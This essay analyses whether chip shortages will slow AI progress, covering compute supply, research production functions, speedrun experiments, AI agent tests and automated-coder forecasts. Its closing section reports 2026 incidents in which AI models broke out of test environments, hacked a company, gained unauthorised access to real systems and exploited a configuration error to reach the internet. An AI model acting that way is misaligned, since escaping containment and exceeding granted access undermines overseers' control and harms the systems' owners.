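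If the largest run grows by a factor $g_R$ each year and supply grows by $g_S$, the run's share of supply grows by $g_R/g_S$. The number of years before the share rises from $s_0$ to some limit $s_{\max}$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(s_{\max}/s_0)}{\ln(g_R/g_S)}$$

Suppose one developer could never devote more than the equivalent of a quarter of a single quarter's sales to one run. Starting from 4.5% in mid-2025, the limit arrives at very different times:

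| Growth of the largest run | Growth of supply | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2× a year | Mid-2027 |
| 5× a year | 3× a year | Late 2028 |
| 4× a year | 3× a year | Mid-2031 |

After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless it lasted longer or used the chips more efficiently. The 25% limit is a guess. Developers also own chips from earlier quarters, which would postpone the limit. But several companies want to train large models at the same time, and they also need chips to serve customers.

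A developer can also move chips from experiments to its largest training run, since final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. But running fewer experiments could slow the search for better algorithms.

### Whether the bottlenecks will give way

One reason for optimism is that the industry has kept expanding faster than its own forecasts. TSMC raised its 2026 revenue forecast twice between April and October, and expects its capital spending from 2026 to 2028 to be significantly higher than in the previous three years. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he doesn't rule out a dip before then. Analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to rise again in 2027, with an average forecast of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey and a forecast of $90 billion from the bank UBS. Even a flat budget would add capacity each year, because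 most of the money goes to fabs and tools that produce chips for many years.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) offers the broadest support for the optimistic view. It extended the trends in training compute, power and data to 2030, worked out the inputs they would require, and looked for anything that might stop them. In each case it found that the bottleneck could probably be overcome, according to a summary in Epoch AI's annual review (2026). Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the answer, commissioned the report.

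That finding is about what is possible if companies keep investing exponentially more. It doesn't establish that they will, or that suppliers will expand on time. It also predates the shortages of 2026, which make uninterrupted growth until 2030 less likely. A forecast for 2030 could still be right, since four years is long enough to build several rounds of fabs and packaging plants.

Those who doubt that chip factories can keep up have a good case for the next two years. Memory, packaging and N3 wafers all seem to be in short supply, so relieving one shortage may only expose another. Prices are also likely to rise. Suppliers quoted in the press expect TSMC to raise its prices for CoWoS packaging by 10–20%. Tom's Hardware reports possible increases of 5–10% for advanced wafers in 2027, with extra charges that could raise some costs by up to 25%. TSMC has not confirmed any of these increases.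 If they happen and Nvidia passes them on, each dollar will buy less computing power than past trends suggest.

Beyond 2028, money may be a tighter limit than factories. The cost of training frontier models has grown about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a $500 million run would be followed three years later by one costing about $21 billion. Only companies with enormous revenue, or with investors willing to wait for it, could pay for several such runs. Shares in AI-linked companies fell in October 2026 as investors again questioned whether the spending would pay off. Chip orders depend on the same expectations of a return, though a few weeks of falling prices are weak evidence about investment over several years.

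Customers' orders may overstate future demand. Wei said he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but not the total they added up to. Several companies can each sincerely plan to win the same business, but they can't all succeed. TSMC therefore makes its own, more cautious judgement about how much to build. Building too much would leave it with idle fabs that cost tens of billions of dollars, while building too little would make its customers wait. As a result, chips could stay scarce for years even if demand grows as much as optimists expect.

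## Whether algorithms can keep improving without more chips

If chips stay scarce, future gains in coding ability will depend more on better training methods. But researchers also need chips to test new methods. OpenAI used most of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments, not final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar estimates for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. A shortage of chips could therefore slow gains from better algorithms as well as gains from hardware, unless researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments.

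### Research labour and experiment compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves. $K$ is the compute available for experiments, $L$ is research labour, and $F$ combines the two into research effort. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall scale. If $\phi$ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so the same effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

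The dispute is about $F$:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a team short of chips can compensate by thinking more carefully about which experiments to run. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas.

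The table shows how much research effort rises when a developer keeps its experiment compute fixed and adds research labour, perhaps by running AI systems as researchers. The figures are for the case where the two inputs start equal and have equal weight.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
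| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | None |

The rows differ by less than a factor of three with ten times the labour, but by more than a factor of a hundred with a thousand times. We can therefore learn little about a company with millions of AI researchers from past data on companies that hired a few more people per chip.

The middle case, where $\sigma$ is 1, gives a rough idea of the effect of freezing chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. They also put the growth of research labour, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency at about 3-fold a year each. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds of the cost and stops growing while labour keeps growing at the same pace, research effort would grow only about 1.4-fold a year ($3^{1/3}$). Growth in algorithmic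 efficiency would gradually slow to the same rate. It would slow more if labour and compute are complements, and less if they are substitutes.

### Why two estimates gave opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do, which gives

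$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of operations. A test of a new method may be convincing only if the test model is nearly as large as the best current ones, and those keep growing. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run becomes four times bigger, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Higher spending on compute therefore means that a company is switching to a cheaper input in the first version, but paying more for something it can't do without in the second. Whitfill and Wu's estimate for the second version was −0.10. A negative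 elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace full-size experiments at all.

Neither estimate is reliable. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu instead applied a single ratio to every company in every year, based on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The exact ratio doesn't matter, because a constant factor changes only the constant term. But a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, so the second estimate reflects changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

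The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that the two inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

Later work has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model but leaves the role of experiment compute to future research.

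Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that chips are a weaker constraint than the second estimate suggests. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Sceptics often use an elasticity of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, which implies that research could never go more than five or six times faster on today's chips. Forethought considers any limit below a tenfold speed-up implausible, because unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent options.

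Forethought also points out that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments with models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that the best models improve too, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same. But algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though that number fell as the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

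That argument is fairly strong, but it leaves out the growth of the workforce. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year. If progress stayed steady as developers ran fewer full-size experiments and hired many more researchers, labour probably did replace some experiments, but doing so took a lot of extra labour. Forethought cautiously estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

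### Which past advances needed large training runs

If small experiments can reveal the best ideas, a shortage of chips matters less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tests this by separating advances whose benefit depends on scale from those that help about equally at any scale. The researchers classified each advance using published results, then checked five of the advances by training small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives compute-equivalent gains.

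| Advance | Scale-dependent? | Published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
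| FlashAttention | No | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three combined | No | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Two of the methods have a gain of about 1 because they save time or memory instead of operations. FlashAttention makes better use of a chip's fast memory and cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens. In its original 2019 tests, it hardly changed training speed but made text generation about 12 times faster. This speedup became more valuable as models got larger and contexts got longer.

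The small tests fit the classification, but they are weak evidence for it. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full-size run of this kind takes about 600,000. By the reported gains, the scale-dependent methods did not beat the baseline at either size, but those gains also conflict with the paper's loss figures. At 110 million parameters, both sparse and multi-query attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which means a gain above 1 under the paper's definition. Every method labelled independent of scale helped less in the larger model, so their benefits might shrink further in models thousands of times bigger.

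Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the paper, draws a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI. He estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms, and infers that developers with the most compute have a large advantage in research. He doesn't show how he reached 99%. Multiplying the published gains in the table and comparing the two groups on a logarithmic scale gives 86–89%, which is still a large majority. This calculation assumes the gains don't overlap.

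However, an advance that helps only at scale can still need little compute by today's standards. By its developers' figures, the basic Transformer of 2017 took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to train and translated English into German better than a rival system that took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat that training run in about two and a half hours. A developer that bought no more chips could therefore still run experiments far larger than the one that showed the Transformer's value.

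Josephson also argues against Forethought's point about frontier experiments. He thinks mid-sized runs, on dozens or hundreds of H100s, are often enough to identify a promising scale-dependent idea. Leading developers call such runs small, but few independent researchers can afford one. This supports his claim that compute helps research, but it also suggests that developers could keep finding such ideas with the chips they already have.

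The harder case is an idea that pays off only in training runs larger than any yet attempted. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula in which capability $C$ depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability only until $A$ reaches $T$. If training compute stops growing, capability cannot exceed $T^2$, however good the algorithms become. Nobody knows whether such a limit exists or how close current methods are to it.

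### A contest with fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is close to a direct test of whether algorithms can keep improving on fixed hardware. Contestants use eight H100s to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until it predicts a sample of web text to a set accuracy, and the fastest time wins. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

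In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach asked Claude to categorize each record. Changes to the model's architecture, such as different activation functions or extra connections between layers, contributed the most. Almost all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, while better use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1, partly because the starting program already ran efficiently. Gundlach estimates from the cost of reproducing GPT-2 that better use of chips contributed a factor of a little over 2 between 2019 and 2024, though he warns that some of the underlying figures could be off by a factor of four.

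Gundlach estimates the contest's rate of algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year. He treats the 2024 starting point as equivalent to the original GPT-2 and spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019. Over the contest's two years, the rate would be about 6-fold a year, but many early records used techniques already published elsewhere. A more useful figure comes from METR, which studied the contest in July 2026 and found that most records since January 2025 were original. Those records cut the training time by 57% in about 15 months, which is nearly 2-fold a year.

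So algorithms can improve quickly on fixed hardware, at least for a small model trained on fixed data. Experiments were also cheap. Two leading contestants told METR they each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both mostly tried ideas on a single chip and used all eight for the final tests.

A frontier developer can't test a new pre-training method on its largest model in two minutes. METR notes that the effect of such a method may become clear only after millions of dollars of training. The contest's founder has said that some of its tricks probably won't work in larger models, and Gundlach found slightly bigger gains in the small version of the contest than in the medium one. But other ideas from the contest have spread well beyond it, including the optimizer Muon, which contestants invented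 for the speedrun.

### What an improvement costs

METR also estimated how much human work each improvement took. The two contestants recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. An AI model then estimated the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. After METR scaled those estimates up to match the contestants' recollections, each 1% gain since January 2025 took about 16 hours, most of them spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500.

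The cost stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. That is surprising if ideas get harder to find, and METR doubts it would hold over a wider range. The figures are also very uncertain. The AI model estimated about 7 hours for a record that took one contestant 40 hours.

METR then gave six AI models the same task. Each model worked alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. It had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, whereas $10,000 of human labour should buy about 4%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up in a second test.

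METR defines an expenditure horizon as the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and zero for the two oldest models. It depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a person could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if the same improvement took $10,000.

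Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best models' ideas, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". METR partly blames its own software, which encouraged wasteful testing by always keeping all 32 chips available. Even so, current agents seem to run experiments where a good human researcher would think longer, which would mean they need more chips per discovery.

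### Whether AI researchers will speed things up

Much AI research consists of writing and debugging code. Models that code well might therefore find better algorithms, which would produce models that code even better.

AI companies report large effects. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the companies' own figures:

- Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview, a model described in April 2026, made them about four times as productive.
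- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. People often misjudge their own productivity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. OpenAI's figure also has implications for chip use, because a company with a fixed number of chips can't run experiments on the ones its coding agents are using.

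Cunningham and colleagues ask when such gains would become self-sustaining, so that progress accelerates even if human staff and compute stop growing. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have grown about 3-fold a year, so the ratio is 1. The last term is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, estimated at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term, which is the extra research effort from one more point on that index, must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

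To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over that range, each point added $\ln 4 / 16$, or about 9%. This is below the threshold, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, although they think the effect of each point is increasing.

Both numbers could easily change. With the METR survey's range, each point is worth only 2–4%. But the 15% threshold uses an older estimate that methods improve 3-fold a year. Anson Ho's more recent best guess is 10-fold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation is too sensitive to these inputs to show how close AI progress is to the threshold.

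*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that productivity gains are below the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it. It cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that each doubling of research input has produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. Any figure above 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, provided that compute isn't a bottleneck. Whitfill also co-wrote the study of substitution and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams.

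Algorithms would keep improving even below the threshold. In the model, their percentage rate of improvement declines without new inputs because each idea is harder to find than the last.

### Code for the chips themselves

AI research that improves the code run on chips directly increases usable compute. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, whose discoveries cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. In the speedrun, GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that feeds text to the chips after finding in its logs where time was being lost. The change, which the contest's maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch, saved about 0.4%.

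Making programs run faster suits AI systems because a computer can quickly check whether a program is faster and still gives the right answer. But there is little room for improvement, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in such areas, in which AI systems quickly make the easy gains and then progress depends again on the parts of research they can't yet speed up.

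Suppose training has two necessary stages with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and their compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If the two stages start out equal and AI systems make the second ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even an infinite improvement in the second stage would only double overall efficiency.

### How to tell whether chips are the limit

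Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise. The most informative test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI labour.

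A company's budget could also show whether experiments are a bottleneck. If labour and experiments are complements, then as AI labour gets cheaper, experiments should take up a growing share of research spending while progress hardly speeds up. If they are substitutes, the share should shrink. Outsiders can't check this today because developers publish almost nothing about how they divide research compute between running experiments and running AI researchers.

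The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, chips already limit progress. But under the production function with equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 38% when $\sigma$ is 0.7 and by 47% when it is 2.58, and few managers could judge a difference that small. With ten times the labour, research effort would rise 2.4-fold or 4.6-fold, so a trial of that size would distinguish the two values much better, and AI labour may make such trials affordable.

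## What happens to coding forecasts if one driver slows

The simplest forecasts of coding ability extend the past growth of METR's time horizon and leave out both chips and algorithms. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and projected that horizons would double every 218 days. A working month of about 167 hours is eight doublings from 39 minutes, so models would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029.

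The forecast date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If o1's true horizon were twice as long, models would reach a horizon of one working month about seven months sooner. If the horizon had doubled every four months since o1, they would reach it in August 2027, two years sooner.

Forecasts also depend on the kind of task and the required reliability. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, forecasts a 50% reliability horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast for such tasks is closer to hours or days.

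Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting the slowdown. They also expected AI systems to speed up research once time horizons reached tens of hours. A straight-line extrapolation of the trend includes neither effect. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* explicitly derives its forecasts for software engineering and three scientific fields from the inputs, but those forecasts still hold only if the inputs keep growing.

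### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC) \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $E$ is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends only on effective compute. The second has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's formula for research, except that $1-\beta$ replaces $\phi$ and experiment compute is the only input.

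Let $g$ stand for the growth rate of a quantity's logarithm. The first equation then gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. Efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which requires $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate $g$, the two results combine into

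$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ was constant as well, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, for example from 5-fold a year to about 2.2-fold, the horizon's doubling time doubles.

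This forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its computing costs up to 2030, reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth then stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

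Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and OpenAI's spending plans may have changed since. Whether proportionality holds is a more lasting question. The researchers tested part of it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in size. A single slope linking the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of the horizon fitted both families well, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 after allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores but measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

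The largest models fell a little below the line. One reason may be that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the larger ones had less of it per parameter. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the $R^2$ to 0.95 but left some curvature. If the curvature is real, each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less, and a slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

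This test supports a constant $\gamma$, but it doesn't check the second equation, which assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Proportionality depends on that assumption. The historical data can't confirm it either, because research staff also grew steadily over the period, and a model driven partly by labour would fit the same trend.

An appendix adds labour as an input to research. If labour gets two-thirds of the weight and staff grow 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of the 50% found without labour. The cut is still large because training compute also raises the horizon directly. If research labour instead grows 3-fold a year, as some estimates suggest, and compute starts from 5-fold growth, the same formula gives a cut of about 38%.

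### The worked scenarios

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the link between the two drivers. All the figures in this example are arithmetic, not anyone's forecast. Suppose the logarithm of the horizon rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, efficiency grows 3-fold, and the horizon doubles every four months. If the two growth factors change to $c$ and $a$, the new doubling time in months is

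$$T = 4 \times \frac{\ln(5 \times 3)}{\ln(c \times a)}$$

If efficiency gains don't depend on compute, the annual efficiency growth factor $a$ stays at 3 when compute growth slows. If they shrink in proportion to compute growth, both logarithmic growth rates fall by the same percentage. Slowing compute growth from 5-fold to 2-fold a year cuts its logarithmic rate to 43% of what it was, so efficiency growth drops from 3-fold to about 1.6-fold a year.

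| Growth of training compute | Doubling time if efficiency is independent | Doubling time if efficiency shrinks in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2× a year | 6 months | 9 months |
| 1.49× a year | 7 months | 16 months |
| None | 10 months | Never doubles |

In the third row, developers stop increasing their spending and gain compute only from better price-performance, at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year. A tenfold increase in the horizon, from two working days to about a working month, would then take two years if efficiency is independent and about four and a half years if it isn't. At the original pace it would take 13 months.

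In a middle case for the last row, efficiency growth falls to about 1.4-fold a year and the horizon doubles about every 30 months. Efficiency growth might eventually slow this much if research labour keeps growing but chips don't.

Algorithmic progress could also slow. If efficiency stopped improving while compute kept growing 5-fold a year, the doubling time would rise to 6.7 months. That figure assumes efficiency is now growing 3-fold a year. If it is growing 10-fold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, losing those gains would raise the doubling time to 9.7 months.

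The higher estimate also makes a compute slowdown less harmful if the drivers are independent. Doubling times in the second and third rows would be 5.2 and 5.8 months. The proportional column wouldn't change, because there the horizon's growth rate always falls by the same percentage as compute's growth rate. Whether efficiency depends on chips therefore matters even more if efficiency is growing very fast.

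### Faster horizons without faster compute

Progress since 2024 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the horizon's growth rate is strictly proportional to that of compute. Epoch AI found that horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Under strict proportionality, that would require compute to grow about 9.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a change from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time would require about 17-fold. No public estimate of training compute shows growth close to either rate.

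A defender of the model can answer that it concerns all research and development compute, including experiments, which outsiders can't see. But the computing power of all AI chips sold grew only about 3-fold a year between late 2023 and late 2025. One company could expand much faster by taking a larger share of the chips, though the leading developers couldn't all do so for long.

A better defence is that developers began using compute differently. They expanded reinforcement learning from a very small base, and their AI systems used more inference compute, which the model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves out. Both changes could raise the horizon quickly for a while. But once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can't grow faster than the total for long. The horizon's doubling time could then lengthen again, even if total training compute keeps growing 5-fold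 a year.

Efficiency may also have improved much faster than 3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from the Llama and Qwen models that the horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.454. At that rate, effective compute would have to grow almost 100-fold a year for the horizon to double every four months. With training compute growing 5-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow about 20-fold, which is within Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The worked example reaches the same doubling time with only 3-fold efficiency growth because it implies a higher power, 0.77.

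Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of efficiency growth, which includes post-training, is about 3.5-fold a year. Its 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, which is wide enough to include a large acceleration. The estimate also depends on a slope from only two model families.

AI systems may have contributed as well. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only while compute limits research and AI labour has not begun to drive a self-sustaining acceleration. The reported speedup suggests that a model without research labour is missing something important, though it doesn't show that such an acceleration has begun.

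The evidence since 2024 therefore counts against treating the proportional column as an exact rule. It is weaker evidence that efficiency gains would continue if compute growth slowed, because reasoning models arrived while developers' stocks of chips were growing quickly. A result between the two columns seems most likely, which means a doubling time of six to nine months if compute grows 2-fold a year.

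### Forecasts of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

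That update relies less on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how far the trend will bend upwards as effective compute grows, and the AI Futures Project found that the amount of bend can change the predicted date enormously. It now combines horizons with the leading AI developer's revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

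Uplift carries the most weight. In the simple version of the method, the quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2-fold today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20-fold. The time remaining is

$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{2 - 1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

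which falls in the first half of 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.4-fold, the wait would be 28 months. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, it would be 42.

These inputs are uncertain. The five-month figure comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, first at 1.25-fold and seven months later at 4-fold. Kokotajlo adjusted for this because the model in the second survey was unusually strong and colleagues thought growth was slower. He also treats 1.04-fold, from a METR study that probably understated the benefit, as a rough lower bound.

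All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. A separate check compares real progress with *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

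The simple uplift calculation assumes that effective compute keeps growing at its current rate. If growth in training compute immediately fell to 2-fold a year, and uplift slowed as much as the horizon does in the worked scenarios, then by the same kind of arithmetic Kokotajlo's 21 months would become about 32 with independent efficiency gains and about 49 with proportional ones. The AI Futures Project's full model includes changes in compute, human labour and AI help with research, but its compute inputs date from December 2025.

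Other members of the group forecast slower progress than the model does. Eli Lifland sets his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, since the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. The model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, which Brendan Halstead lowered to 60% and 80%. All the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude deliberate slowdowns.

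### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to slow down in 2026. After its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

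Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed by the company in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic then paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

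OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

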